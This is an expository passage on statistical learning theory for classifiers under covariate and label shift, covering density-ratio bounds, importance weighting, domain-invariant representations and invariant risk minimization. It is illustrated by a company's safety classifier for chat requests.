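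The bound is much weaker for the company's own classifier. Its 80 errors in 2,000 tests put the source error below about 4.8% with 95% confidence, so the bound is 24% if B is 5 and exceeds 100% if B is 50. More testing would not lower these bounds much. Ben-David notes as a drawback that the bound can become meaningless if the error can't fall below some level, for example because the labels are noisy. If reviewers disagree so often that no classifier gets below 1% error, the bound can't be lower than 50% when B is 50.

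Even a bound of 0.15% may be too high for rare events. If dangerous requests make up 0.1% of autumn traffic, a classifier could miss all of them and still satisfy the bound. The company can avoid this problem by applying the same argument to dangerous requests only. Let B₁ be the largest ratio of an input's frequency among dangerous autumn requests to its frequency among dangerous spring requests. The autumn miss rate is then at most B₁ times the spring miss rate. If the classifier catches all of 3,000 dangerous spring requests and B₁ is 50, it misses at most 5% of dangerous requests in autumn. But B₁ is harder to justify than B, because the company cannot tell which autumn requests are dangerous, and the people who write them have a reason to avoid the phrasings used in spring.

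### Importance weighting

The B-times bound treats every error as if it fell on the input whose frequency grew the most. A developer who knows the ratio at each input can instead estimate the target error from m labelled source examples:

estimate = (1/m) × Σ w(xᵢ) × [1 if h mislabels xᵢ, otherwise 0].

This is importance weighting. The expected value of the estimate is exactly the target error, by the same algebra as before without the inequality.

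Suppose chemistry questions rise from 1% of traffic in spring to 20% in autumn, and the mix is otherwise unchanged. The classifier errs on 10% of chemistry questions and 1% of the rest, so its error rises from 1.09% to 2.8%. Weighting the spring data to match autumn gives chemistry questions a weight of 20 and all others a weight of about 0.81. The B-times bound is 20 times the spring error, or about 22%, whereas the weighted estimate averages 2.8%.

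The estimate can also be very noisy. A test set of 2,000 spring pairs contains about 20 chemistry questions, and the classifier gets about two of them wrong. Each of those mistakes adds 20/2,000, or one percentage point, to the estimate, so one more or one fewer of these mistakes would move it from 2.8% to 3.8% or 1.8%.

Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010), in *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, measure this noise by the average of the squared weights on source inputs, here written M₂. The weights have an average of 1 and a variance of M₂ − 1, and M₂ never exceeds B. By a common rule of thumb, m weighted examples are worth about m/M₂ ordinary ones. In the chemistry example M₂ is 4.65, so the 2,000 spring pairs are worth about 430. For a fixed classifier and known weights, Cortes and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

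ErrT(h) ≤ estimate + 2B log(1/δ) / (3m) + √( 2 M₂ log(1/δ) / m ).

At 95% confidence, the two extra terms add about 14 percentage points with 2,000 pairs and 1.7 with 100,000, so a company with the larger test set could report a bound of about 4.5% instead of 22%. For a classifier with almost no errors, the B-times bound is tighter. With no mistakes in 100,000 tests, B = 50 and M₂ known only to be at most 50, the B-times bound is 0.15%, while the extra terms come to 5.6%.

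Some noise of this kind is unavoidable. Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound for classes that include a classifier with maximal loss on every input. Under a condition on the sample size, there is at least a small, fixed probability that the estimate for some classifier in the class is off by √((M₂ − 1)/4m) or more.

In many natural cases the ratio has no maximum. If source and target are bell curves of equal width with different centres, the ratio grows without limit in one of the tails. Cortes and colleagues show that a guarantee still holds if M₂ is finite, but their bound then shrinks like m^(−3/8) instead of m^(−1/2). For bell curves, M₂ is finite when the source's standard deviation is more than about 0.71 times the target's. In an experiment with mixtures of bell curves, the error of the importance-weighted classifier fell quickly when the source's standard deviation was 0.75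 times the target's. At 0.3 times, the error was still close to 50% after 5,000 examples, because a few extreme source points received enormous weights and determined the result.

Practitioners often cap the largest weights to prevent this. In the experiment at 0.75, capping made no difference until it reached the largest 1% of weights, and then performance got worse. Those weights were large because the target contained many such inputs, so capping them threw away information.

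Cortes and colleagues assume that the weights are known. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, train a neural network to estimate them. The resulting error combines the sampling noise just described, which shrinks as labelled data accumulate, with a bias from mistakes in the learned weights, which more labels don't reduce. If the learned weights are wrong by an average of 0.02 across source inputs, this bias can shift the estimate of the classifier's error by up to two percentage points.

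Enabe and Provasi also compute error certificates for real tabular datasets. They report that in one case a certificate held less often than guaranteed, and across the data splits the failures matched the size of the shift in labels. They conclude that the covariate shift assumption had failed and that the certificate itself was sound. That seems right, but it would not help the company, which has no autumn labels and so could not tell whether its own certificate had failed.

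### Prediction sets and worst-case targets

Conformal prediction returns a set of plausible labels and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. The usual method scores how badly each held-out label fits its input, then excludes a label for a new input only if its score is worse than about 90% of the held-out scores. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) weight the held-out scores and the new input by the density ratio. If the ratio is known and covariate shift holds, the sets contain the true label at least 90% of the time on the target, for any sample size and any underlying model, and the ratio needs no cap. However, the sets become uninformative on unfamiliar inputs. With 2,000 held-out pairs, the weights add up to about 2,000, so an autumn input with a ratio of 300 carries about 13% of the total weight. This exceeds the 10%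 tolerance, so the set must contain both "dangerous" and "harmless". The guarantee is also an average over inputs and applies to the sets, so it does not bound the error of a classifier that gives a single answer.

Distributionally robust methods bound the worst error over a family of possible targets. If the family consists of every target with a density ratio of at most 5, the worst target puts all its weight on the fifth of source traffic where the classifier errs most. A classifier with a 4% source error then has a worst-case error of 20% if it is always wrong on certain inputs and always right on the rest. If every input instead has the same 4% chance of an error because reviewers disagree slightly about each one, the worst case is still 4%, and the B-times bound of 20% is needlessly high. *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* (Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong,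 2020) trains models against this kind of worst case and gives finite-sample guarantees. Other families limit the variance V of the ratio instead of its maximum. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then gives ErrT(h) ≤ ErrS(h) + √(V × ErrS(h) × (1 − ErrS(h))), which holds even for an unbounded ratio. A source error of 0.003% and a variance of 1 give a bound of about 0.55%.

### Where would the company get B?

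All these guarantees take the ratio, or some limit on it, as given. Samples can show that B is large but not that it is small. If 100 of 100,000 autumn inputs use a certain encoding and none of 100,000 spring inputs do, the encoding's share of spring traffic is probably below 0.003%. Its ratio is therefore probably at least 33, but it could be a million or even infinite.

A company need not claim that the cap holds everywhere. It can pick a value of B and treat the classifier as wrong on all the traffic that exceeds it. If τ_B is the share of target traffic with a ratio above B, then

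ErrT(h) ≤ B × ErrS(h) + τ_B.

If 0.2% of autumn traffic has a ratio over the limit of 50, the error-free test above gives a bound of 0.35%. Assuming 0.2% is a more modest claim than assuming a universal cap, and closer to what someone who knows the traffic could judge. But someone still has to defend that figure, and rare inputs, whose ratios are the hardest to estimate, may account for most of it.

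### An example where reweighting helps and one where it hurts

The 2010 impossibility paper gives two examples meant to show that reweighting cannot be trusted. In Example 7, with the parameter ε set to 0.1, source inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, and target inputs are uniform between 0.9 and 1. The label is 0 for inputs between 0.7 and 0.9, and 1 for all others. The classifiers are thresholds that output 1 below a cutoff and 0 above it. Example 8 has the same inputs and source labels, but all its target labels are 0.

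| Cutoff | Source error | Target error in Example 7 | Target error in Example 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% | 100% |

Ordinary training picks the cutoff of 0.7 because it has the lowest source error. Reweighting puts all the weight on the source points between 0.9 and 1, which have label 1, so it picks the cutoff of 1. This lowers the target error from 100% to 0 in Example 7 and raises it from 0 to 100% in Example 8. Ben-David and colleagues call the first result a "tremendous success" and the second an "embarrassing failure". Yet λ, d and the learner's data are almost the same in both examples.

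Example 7 also shows that the B-times bound can be tight. The target is ten times as dense as the source between 0.9 and 1, so B is 10. For the cutoff of 0.7, the bound is 10 × 10% = 100%, which is the true error.

Example 8 as printed is not an example of covariate shift, because the labelling rule changes wherever the two distributions overlap. Source inputs between 0.9 and 1 have label 1, while target inputs in the same range have label 0. Someone who holds the view in this section can fairly reply that the example breaks their assumption of a fixed labelling rule. Ben-David and colleagues avoid this problem in the proof of their theorem by alternating source and target points in the last part of the range, so that no input occurs in both distributions.

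This repair preserves covariate shift but violates the coverage condition. The density ratio is now infinite at the target's points, so a learner using exact ratios would have no source examples to weight. Methods that match the two samples over whole intervals, such as the one by Mansour and colleagues that the paper discusses, can still fail this way because they treat neighbouring points as interchangeable. The two examples are therefore a good argument against reweighting when only covariate shift is known to hold, but they do not refute the claim that covariate shift and a modest B are enough together.

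### A ratio of 2 does not make learning easy

A more serious objection grants both assumptions. Ben-David and Urner (2012), in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, consider a learner who knows that covariate shift holds, that B is at most 2, and that some classifier in a very small class makes no mistakes at all on the target. They prove that for every finite set X of possible inputs there is a class of VC dimension 1 for which this knowledge is not enough. With s labelled source examples and t unlabelled target inputs, no learner can guarantee a target error of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

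s + t < √( (1 − 2(ε + δ)) × |X| ),

where |X| is the number of possible inputs and ε + δ is less than 1/2. If an input consists of 100 yes-or-no features, |X| is about 10^30. For ε = δ = 0.1 the learner would need some 870 trillion examples.

A simple construction explains the square root. The possible inputs are split at random into two equal halves, one labelled 1 and the other 0. The source is uniform over all the inputs and the target is uniform over one of the halves, so the density ratio is never more than 2. The class contains two classifiers, one that always answers 1 and one that always answers 0. One of them is perfect on the target, so the learner only has to find out which half the target occupies. Since the halves follow no pattern, the learner gets no information until a target input matches a labelled source input. As with shared birthdays, a match becomes likely only when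 the sample size approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. With a trillion possible inputs and 100,000 examples from each distribution, the chance of at least one match is about 1%.

The theorem is consistent with the B-times bound. Each of the two constant classifiers is wrong on half of the source, and doubling that gives a bound of 1, which is correct but uninformative. In the same construction, a classifier with a source error of 0.003% would have a target error of at most 0.006%, but such a classifier is hard to find when the labels have no pattern to learn. The theorem therefore matters to developers who are still looking for a good classifier. It does not affect a company that already has one with a very low measured source error.

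Ben-David makes a similar distinction. If the learner knows a class of finite VC dimension that contains a perfect classifier for the source, ordinary training on source data also succeeds on the target, without target inputs. Knowing a class that contains a perfect classifier for the target is much less useful, because the learner has no target labels to identify that classifier.

In *Learning with non-Standard Supervision*, Urner (2013) concludes from the lower bound that reweighting methods in general require unrealistically large samples. In certain settings, however, Ben-David and Urner give a learner whose sample size almost matches the lower bound, and nearly all of its data can be unlabelled target inputs. It needs only as many labelled source examples as the VC dimension would ordinarily require. This helps if there are millions of possible inputs, but hardly at all for conversations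 with a chat model, where there are far more.

### Coverage in high dimensions

Even a cap of 50 on the density ratio can be a very strong restriction when inputs have many features. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows this for comparisons between people who received a treatment and people who did not. Statisticians commonly assume that everyone's probability of treatment, given their recorded characteristics, lies between some η and 1 − η. If the groups are equally large, this caps the density ratio between them at (1 − η)/η, which is 49 for η = 0.02.

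The reason the cap is restrictive takes only a few steps.

1. Take any numerical feature f of the inputs. The difference between its target average and its source average equals the source average of (w − 1) × (f − the source average of f).
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the standard deviation of w times the standard deviation of f. Since the variance of w is at most B − 1, the average of f can shift by at most √(B − 1) standard deviations.
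3. Now take p uncorrelated features, each with a standard deviation of 1, and let f be their sum, with signs chosen so that all the shifts add up. The standard deviation of f is √p, so the shifts add up to at most √((B − 1)p).
4. The average shift per feature is therefore at most √((B − 1)/p).

With B = 50, the average shift can be at most 0.7 standard deviations for 100 features and 0.07 for 10,000. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) restates the result as a requirement that the groups' means be nearly balanced on average across all features, and calls this a strong requirement when there are many features.

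Small shifts in many features combine to produce an enormous density ratio. Suppose that inputs have 1,000 independent yes-or-no features, each present in 50% of spring inputs and 55% of autumn inputs. The largest density ratio is then 1.1^1000, or about 10^41. The average squared weight M₂ is 1.01^1000, or about 21,000, so by the rule of thumb above, 100,000 labelled spring examples are about as useful as five labelled autumn examples.

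D'Amour and colleagues also point out that two assumptions researchers usually make together are in tension. Recording more characteristics makes it more plausible that nothing relevant has been left out, but makes overlap harder to satisfy. The same applies to the company. If the classifier's input is the whole conversation together with the user's history, reviewers' labels very probably depend on nothing else, so the labelling rule is likely to stay fixed, but almost no autumn input has a close match in spring. If the input is only the number of words, coverage is nearly perfect, but the share of dangerous texts among those with 200 words can easily change.

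The objection is weakened by the fact that features in real data are rarely independent. When the share of chemistry questions rose from 1% to 20%, thousands of word frequencies changed together, yet the ratio never exceeded 20. B can stay small in any number of dimensions when the proportions of familiar kinds of traffic change. The objection is strongest when the inputs themselves change in many small, unrelated ways, as they may when an update to the chat model alters the style of every response.

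Another response is to compute the ratio on a short summary of the input, such as the classifier's score. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) warn in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* that covariate shift can fail for a summary even if it holds for the full input. Inputs with the same summary may have different labels, and the proportions of those inputs can change between domains.

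### Weaker conditions than a cap on the ratio

The B-times bound compares the source and target input by input, which makes little sense if no two inputs are identical. Some researchers therefore compare small regions and assume that nearby inputs tend to have the same label. Urner and colleagues call their version of this assumption probabilistic Lipschitzness. For a labelling rule that gives every input a definite label, it limits φ(k), the probability that an input lies within 1/k of one with the opposite label. The boundary between "dangerous" and "harmless" must then run through regions where few inputs occur.

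Ben-David gives a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour rule, which labels each target input like the closest labelled source example. Let the inputs be points in a cube of dimension D with sides of length 1, and let B now be the largest density ratio over regions from a suitable family instead of single points. With m labelled examples, the expected target error is at most

2 × (lowest possible target error) + φ(k) + 4kB √D × m^(−1/(D+1))

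for every k. This setting answers the complaint that covariate shift says nothing when inputs never repeat, and Urner shows that, under some conditions on the family of regions, a developer can estimate the regional ratio from unlabelled samples.

The last term shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. Halving it takes 8 times as many labels if D is 2 and about two million times as many if D is 20. Text classifiers typically represent their inputs with hundreds of numbers. The assumption about labels is also doubtful when some users have a motive to break it. A person who rewords a forbidden request until it resembles a harmless one is deliberately placing inputs near the boundary.

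Kpotufe's *Some Recent Insights on Transfer Learning* describes a condition, from joint work with Martinet, that allows the ratio of target to source probability to become infinite at a controlled rate. For every target input x and every radius r up to 1, the source probability of the ball of radius r around x must be at least a constant times r^γ times its target probability. The number γ is the transfer exponent. If γ is 0, the ratio over small balls is bounded. If the source fills a square and the target lies along a line inside it, the pointwise ratio is infinite because the line has no area, but γ is only 1. Nearest-neighbour methods can still learn in this case because every point on the line has source examples close by.

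A larger γ makes learning slower but not impossible. In one of Kpotufe's settings, with two-dimensional inputs, a smooth labelling rule and few inputs near the decision boundary, the best achievable excess error with m source labels shrinks like m^(−1/2) when γ is 0 and like m^(−1/3) when γ is 2. Reducing the excess error tenfold therefore takes 100 times as many source labels when γ is 0 and 1,000 times as many when γ is 2. Unlabelled target data improve these rates by at most a constant factor.

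*On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2019) defines a transfer exponent ρ in terms of classifiers instead of inputs. For every classifier in H, the excess target error raised to the power ρ must be at most a constant times the excess source error, where excess error is measured relative to the best classifier in H. With ρ = 2 and a constant of 1, an excess source error of 0.01% allows an excess target error of 1%. *A More Unified Theory of Transfer Learning* (2024) generalises this to a function δ(ε), the largest excess target error among classifiers whose excess source error is at most ε. In the earlier example with safety scores, cutoffs of 0.2 and 0.6 both fitted every spring label, but one of them was wrong on every autumn pair. In that case δ(0) is 1, and no amount of spring data could rule out the wrong cutoff.

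These conditions describe precisely when a good source classifier stays good. But δ(ε) and ρ are defined by target errors, so a company without autumn labels cannot measure them. The conditions also limit only how much a classifier's target error exceeds that of the best classifier in the class. A safety argument depends on the total error, which includes the best classifier's target error, and the company does not know that either.

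Kalavasis, Zadik and Zampetakis (2024), in *Transfer Learning Beyond Bounded Density Ratios*, obtain guarantees by assuming more about the function to be learned. They study low-degree polynomials, whose behaviour on the source limits how they can behave elsewhere. For example, two straight lines that differ by at most 0.01 on the interval from 0 to 0.5 can differ by at most 0.03 on the interval from 0 to 1, even if the source covers only the first half and the density ratio is infinite on the rest. The maximum difference grows by a factor of 3 for straight lines, 17 for polynomials of degree 2 and about 23 million for degree 10. Extrapolation is safe, then, only for very simple functions, and only if the true function is one of them. It may suit a physical measurement with a known law, but nobody has proposed a comparable law for which texts reviewers will call dangerous.

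Liu, Fan and colleagues (2026) keep the covariate shift assumption but don't assume that the ratio is capped or that the developer knows the ratio. They require some moment of the ratio above the second to be finite, which is slightly stronger than requiring a finite M₂. They first estimate a relative ratio, which compares the target with a mixture of the source and target. If the mixture is half and half, this relative ratio never exceeds 2, which makes it easier to learn. They then truncate the estimate and convert it to the ordinary ratio.

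Converting the relative ratio back to an ordinary one magnifies small errors. An ordinary ratio of 50 corresponds to a relative ratio of 1.961, and an ordinary ratio of 1,000 to one of 1.998, so the estimate must be very precise where the ratio is large. This is partly why the method needs so much unlabelled data. The number of unlabelled inputs from each distribution may have to grow as the square of the number of labelled examples, depending on how smooth the relative ratio is. For 10,000 labelled examples, that would suggest around 100 million unlabelled inputs from each season, ignoring constants.

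A large provider may have that much traffic, but the guarantee is about how fast a newly trained regression function approaches the true one. Its constants depend on the smoothness and the moments of a ratio that nobody has observed. The company would have to assume values for those too to get a numerical bound on the error of the classifier already in use.

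## The view that one classifier or one invariant feature serves both distributions

A cap on the density ratio gives no guarantee about inputs that the source never produces, such as the encoded requests that first appeared in autumn. The classical bound still covers them if the discrepancy d and the joint error λ are both small. Many researchers therefore defend a different assumption, that some single classifier does well on both distributions, which makes λ small.

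The best argument for this view is that people apply one concept to both distributions. Someone who can read a handwritten 7 on white paper can also read it on top of a photograph, and a reviewer who knows why certain instructions are dangerous applies the same knowledge to spring and autumn traffic. If the labelling rule stays fixed and gives every input a definite label, the rule is itself a classifier that makes no mistakes in either season, so λ is 0 for any class that contains it. Large neural networks can represent such a wide range of functions that one of them is probably close to the reviewers' rule.

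Some evidence also comes from cases with no coverage at all. Johansson and colleagues discuss a benchmark in which a model trained on MNIST, a set of plain handwritten digits, must read MNIST-M, which lays such digits over colour photographs. No MNIST-M image could occur in MNIST, and guessing would be right about 10% of the time. Earlier researchers still reached over 55% accuracy on MNIST-M with labelled MNIST images alone, over 80% when they added unlabelled MNIST-M images, and over 95% with MNIST-M labels. Johansson and colleagues take these results as support for the view that some features look alike in both sets and nearly determine the digit. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu (2026), in *Rural Readiness*, start from a similar hope about medicine. A diagnostic tool built at one hospital often does worse at another, but human populations may be similar enough for some rule to have a small error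 in all of them.

### A larger class lowers the joint error and raises the discrepancy

If λ is too large, a richer hypothesis class H may lower it, since λ is a minimum over H. But the added classifiers may also raise d, and can't lower it, because d is a maximum over pairs of classifiers in H.

*On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes et al., 2019) considers a class of just two classifiers, one that always answers 0 and one that always answers 1. Neither answer depends on the input, so the distance d between source and target is 0. But if 10% of spring pairs and 20% of autumn pairs are dangerous, λ is 0.3. By contrast, the class of all possible functions has a λ of 0 and a d of 1 when the domains share no inputs, as in the twelve-point example.

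If the class has a single member h, its discrepancy is 0, since h never disagrees with itself, and λ is ErrS(h) + ErrT(h). The classical bound then becomes ErrT(h) ≤ 2 ErrS(h) + ErrT(h), which is always true but useless for bounding ErrT(h), because ErrT(h) appears on both sides.

Some class in between may have a small d + λ. *The Role of Embedding Complexity in Domain-invariant Representations* (2019) describes this trade-off for neural networks, and *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) reports experiments on it. As the experimenters added layers to the part of the network that computes features, the target error first fell and then rose. They could see where the error began to rise because they had target labels.

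A company with labels for spring traffic but none for autumn, the target, cannot find a classifier that works on both by training a larger model. A larger model adds classifiers that fit every spring label but differ on autumn traffic, and the company cannot tell from the spring data which of them is right. More spring labels do not help either, because λ, the lowest combined error that a single classifier can achieve on the two seasons, includes the error on autumn traffic. Redko and colleagues cite an analysis of how to estimate λ consistently, but the method needs some labelled target data.

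### Making source and target look alike

A developer who assumes that λ is small can train a model to reduce the other two terms of the bound, the source error and the discrepancy. Domain-adversarial neural networks, which Ganin and colleagues introduced in 2016, do this with three components. An encoder turns each input into a list of features, a label classifier predicts the label from those features, and a domain classifier predicts whether the features came from the source or the target. Training adjusts the encoder so that the label classifier does well on source examples and the domain classifier does badly on inputs from both domains.

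If this works perfectly, the features have the same distribution in source and target, and are called aligned or domain-invariant. The discrepancy between source and target, as measured by classifiers that see only the features, is then 0, and the bound is the source error plus λ.

But λ is now defined over a different class, the classifiers that see only the encoder's output. Johansson and colleagues prove that an encoder cannot raise the discrepancy or lower the joint error, because it only removes classifiers from the original class. Wu, Kaushik and colleagues (2019), in *Domain Adaptation with Asymmetrically-Relaxed Distribution Alignment*, add that nobody can sensibly assume a small λ in advance if λ depends on the encoder that training finds. The assumption would have to cover every encoder that achieves a low source error and good alignment, and some of these may have a large λ.

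Zhao and colleagues give an example of a terrible one. Source inputs are uniform between −1 and 0, and have label 1 above −1/2. Target inputs are uniform between 1 and 2, and have label 1 below 3/2. A classifier that answers 1 between −1/2 and 3/2 makes no mistakes on either, so λ is 0. Now let the encoder add 1 to every source input and subtract 1 from every target input. Both sets of features are uniform between 0 and 1, and alignment is perfect. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. At every point, any classifier is wrong in exactly one of the two domains, so

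ErrS(h) + ErrT(h) = 1.

The encoder has raised λ from 0 to 1, and a classifier with no source errors gets every target input wrong.

A different encoder, which reflects the target inputs by replacing x with 2 − x, would have worked. It also gives perfect alignment, but with label 1 in the upper half in both domains. The two encoders achieve the same source error and the same alignment, so the training data can't be used to choose the one that works.

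An encoder can also fail by discarding information. Johansson and colleagues give an example with two features, adapted here to chat requests. Half of all requests are dangerous in both spring and autumn, and reviewers judge them only by content. In spring the dangerous requests are all curt and the harmless ones all polite, and in autumn this is reversed. If the encoder keeps only the tone, half the requests are curt in each season, so the features are aligned. But the rule "curt means dangerous" makes no mistakes in spring and is always wrong in autumn. An encoder that keeps only the content is also aligned, and it allows a classifier to make no mistakes in either season. The labelling rule never changes and a perfect aligned representation exists, but the data are not enough to identify it.

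Johansson and colleagues then prove a bound with a separate term for this loss of information. The term measures how much more the loss increases error on the target than on the source. It is 0 if the encoder is reversible, but a reversible encoder cannot improve coverage. An encoder that discards information can make the two seasons overlap, but the size of the term then depends on the target labels.

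### When label proportions differ

If the label proportions differ between source and target, perfect alignment guarantees errors with any encoder, whereas the earlier failures depend on an unlucky one. Wu and colleagues give the example of a source with 50% dogs and a target with 25%. With aligned features, a classifier predicts "dog" equally often in both domains. If it makes no source errors, it predicts "dog" for half of the target, so at least 25% of its target predictions are wrong.

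The same counting argument works when the source error is not zero. Let ρS and ρT be the shares of label 1 in the source and target. The share of inputs that the classifier labels 1 differs from ρS by at most ErrS(h) and from ρT by at most ErrT(h). Since this share is the same in both domains, ErrS(h) + ErrT(h) is at least |ρS − ρT|.

Zhao and colleagues prove a bound of this kind that also applies when alignment is imperfect. They measure the difference between two distributions P and Q by the Jensen–Shannon distance J, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outcomes in common. With H(P) for the entropy of P in bits,

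J(P, Q)² = H((P + Q)/2) − (H(P) + H(Q))/2.

Write J_labels for the distance between the source and target proportions of labels, and J_features for the distance between the source and target features. If J_labels is at least as large as J_features, then

ErrS(h) + ErrT(h) ≥ ½ (J_labels − J_features)².

The proof has four steps.

1. The classifier sees only the features, so the distance between its source answers and its target answers is at most J_features.
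2. By the triangle inequality, J_labels is at most the distance from source labels to source answers, plus J_features, plus the distance from target answers to target labels.
3. The distance between the labels and the answers in one domain is at most the square root of the error there, so J_labels − J_features ≤ √ErrS(h) + √ErrT(h).
4. Squaring both sides and using (√a + √b)² ≤ 2(a + b) gives the result.

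Suppose that half of the company's spring test pairs are dangerous but only 10% of autumn pairs are. The average of the two proportions is 30%, and the entropies of 30%, 50% and 10% are 0.881, 1 and 0.469 bits. The last two entropies average 0.735, so J_labels² is 0.881 − 0.735, or about 0.147, and J_labels is 0.383. With perfect alignment, the two errors must therefore add up to at least 7.3%. The simple count gives a much stronger bound of 40%. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their bound is not always the tightest. Alignment can also be unsafe when the proportions are equal. In their example with the shifted intervals, both domains have equal numbers of each label, so the bound is 0, but the errors add up to 1.

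A small difference in class proportions can make a classifier miss a large share of rare events. Suppose dangerous requests rise from 0.1% of traffic in spring to 0.2% in autumn. An aligned classifier with no spring errors flags 0.1% of traffic in both seasons, so it misses at least half of the dangerous autumn requests, although its overall autumn error may be only 0.1%.

Experiments support this. Zhao and colleagues trained domain-adversarial networks on pairs of digit datasets with different proportions of each digit. Target accuracy rose quickly in the first ten iterations and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept rising. Wu and colleagues provide better evidence about the cause because they varied the proportions deliberately. They trained on MNIST or on USPS, another set of handwritten digits, with all ten digits equally common. The target was the other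 dataset, with either all ten digits or only five of them. The table gives target accuracy, and its last column gives the range over six versions of a relaxed form of alignment that Wu and colleagues propose.

| Source and target | Source labels only | Full alignment | Relaxed alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST to USPS, all digits | 66.7% | 78.5% | 72.3–82.0% |
| MNIST to USPS, digits 0–4 | 74.3% | 50.0% | 71.6–81.0% |
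| MNIST to USPS, digits 5–9 | 59.5% | 28.2% | 48.7–67.5% |
| USPS to MNIST, all digits | 49.4% | 81.9% | 58.5–78.8% |
| USPS to MNIST, digits 0–4 | 69.4% | 57.6% | 68.2–86.6% |
| USPS to MNIST, digits 5–9 | 30.3% | 37.1% | 34.7–45.4% |

Full alignment helped a great deal when the target contained all the digits, but when half the digits were missing from the target, it did worse than ordinary training in three out of four cases.

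### Relaxed alignment

Wu and colleagues only cap the density ratio of the features, rather than requiring the features to be equally common in both domains. The cap ensures that every feature value common in the target also occurs reasonably often in the source. In the example with dogs and cats, a cap of 1.5 allows a perfect classifier, because cats rise from 50% to 75%. If dangerous pairs fall from 50% to 10%, harmless ones rise from 50% to 90%, so the cap must be at least 1.8.

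A cap alone does not stop the encoder from placing target dogs among source cats. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues assume that the target is connected to the source. Suppose the source contains small and medium-sized cats and dogs, and the target contains medium-sized and large ones. A series of dogs, each only slightly different from the next, connects a large dog to a medium-sized one. If the encoder changes its output gradually and keeps source cats and source dogs well apart, no small step can cross the gap, so the large dog ends up on the same side as the medium-sized one.

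Their theorem allows each of these conditions to fail for a small share of inputs. If B is the cap on the density ratio of the features, then

ErrT(h) ≤ B × ErrS(h) + 3δ₁ + 2Bδ₂ + δ₃.

- δ₁ is the share of target inputs whose features exceed the cap.
- δ₂ is the share of source inputs that one must leave out so that the features of the two classes lie at least a distance Δ apart.
- δ₃ is the share of target inputs with no suitable chain to a source input with the same label. Each step in the chain must be shorter than Δ/L, where L is the most by which the encoder can stretch a distance.

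With B = 1.8, a source error of 1%, δ₁ and δ₂ both 1%, and δ₃ 5%, the bound is 1.8 + 3 + 3.6 + 5 = 13.4%. Unlike λ, δ₃ depends on the data and on constants fixed in advance, so a subject-matter expert could in principle judge it before anyone trains the model.

Without autumn labels, the company could check everything except δ₃. A small δ₃ is plausible for requests that users reword a little at a time. But a request in Base64 looks nothing like its plain version, and there may be no series of intermediate requests linking the two. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption may fail when the two domains are completely separate.

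With USPS digits 5–9 as the target, the six relaxed versions ranged from 48.7% to 67.5% accuracy, and ordinary training reached 59.5%. The company has no target labels, so it can't use them to pick the best version.

### Features that predict the label in every environment

Alignment is the wrong goal if the features that matter become more or less common. *Invariant Risk Minimization*, by Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), proposes looking for features that predict the label in the same way everywhere, however common they are. In the paper's example, a classifier learns to tell cows from camels using pictures in which most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand. It learns to recognise the background, so it fails on a cow at the beach, where the animal's shape would still have identified it.

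Methods for finding invariant features use training data from several environments, such as different countries, hospitals or months. An encoder g is invariant if the expected label given the features, E[Y | g(X) = z], is the same in every environment for each feature value z that occurs in them. This is the covariate shift assumption applied to selected features instead of the whole input. Invariance is linked to causation because the causes of a label often keep their effect when other things change. Arjovsky and colleagues compare this to gravitation, where the same equations hold for a falling apple and for the planets.

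"Invariant Risk Minimization" illustrates the idea of an invariant feature with coloured digits. The label depends on whether the digit is below 5, but 25% of labels are flipped at random. Each label is assigned a colour, red or green, and an image's colour matches its label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. A classifier that used only colour would have those same accuracies, while one that used only shape could be right 75% of the time in all three environments. Pooling the training data hides the difference between 80% and 90%, which is the only sign during training that colour is unreliable.

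If the invariant features and the label have the same joint distribution in every environment, a classifier that uses only these features has the same error in every environment. This would be excellent for a safety argument, because a classifier with a 4% error in spring would also have a 4% error in autumn. If only the labelling rule given the features is fixed, the company still needs a cap on the density ratio of the features.

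### How many environments are enough?

Invariant risk minimization (IRM) looks for an encoder that lets one classifier be optimal in all the training environments. In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) ask when IRM finds the right features. In their model, an input mixes invariant features, whose joint distribution with the label is the same in every environment, with environmental features, whose relation to the label varies. Both kinds of feature are normally distributed given the label. The learner has unlimited data from each of E training environments.

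If the mixing is linear and there are q environmental features, IRM succeeds when the number of training environments, E, is greater than q, apart from degenerate cases. When E is q or less and the environments' means are linearly independent, some encoder uses environmental features, satisfies the IRM condition exactly and has a lower training error than the best invariant classifier, so IRM selects a classifier that is not invariant.

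A weighted sum of the environmental features looks invariant if its best coefficient is the same in every training environment. Each environment adds one linear equation in the q weights. A solution exists when there are no more equations than weights, though each added environment leaves fewer solutions. A model with 100 environmental features therefore needs 101 environments to rule out such sums. A company that treated each month as an environment would need more than eight years of labelled data, and text probably has far more than 100 features that vary in this way.

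The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct an encoder that uses only the invariant features when an example is close to the training environments, and all the features elsewhere. In high dimensions, almost every training example falls in the region where the encoder uses only invariant features. With 1,000 environmental features and one choice of region size, fewer than one training example in ten trillion lies outside it, so no realistic dataset would reveal the problem. In a new environment far enough away, the classifier behaves almost exactly like one from ordinary training. If the environmental features also reverse their relation to the label strongly enough, its error exceeds 97.5% minus a term that shrinks as the new environment moves further away.

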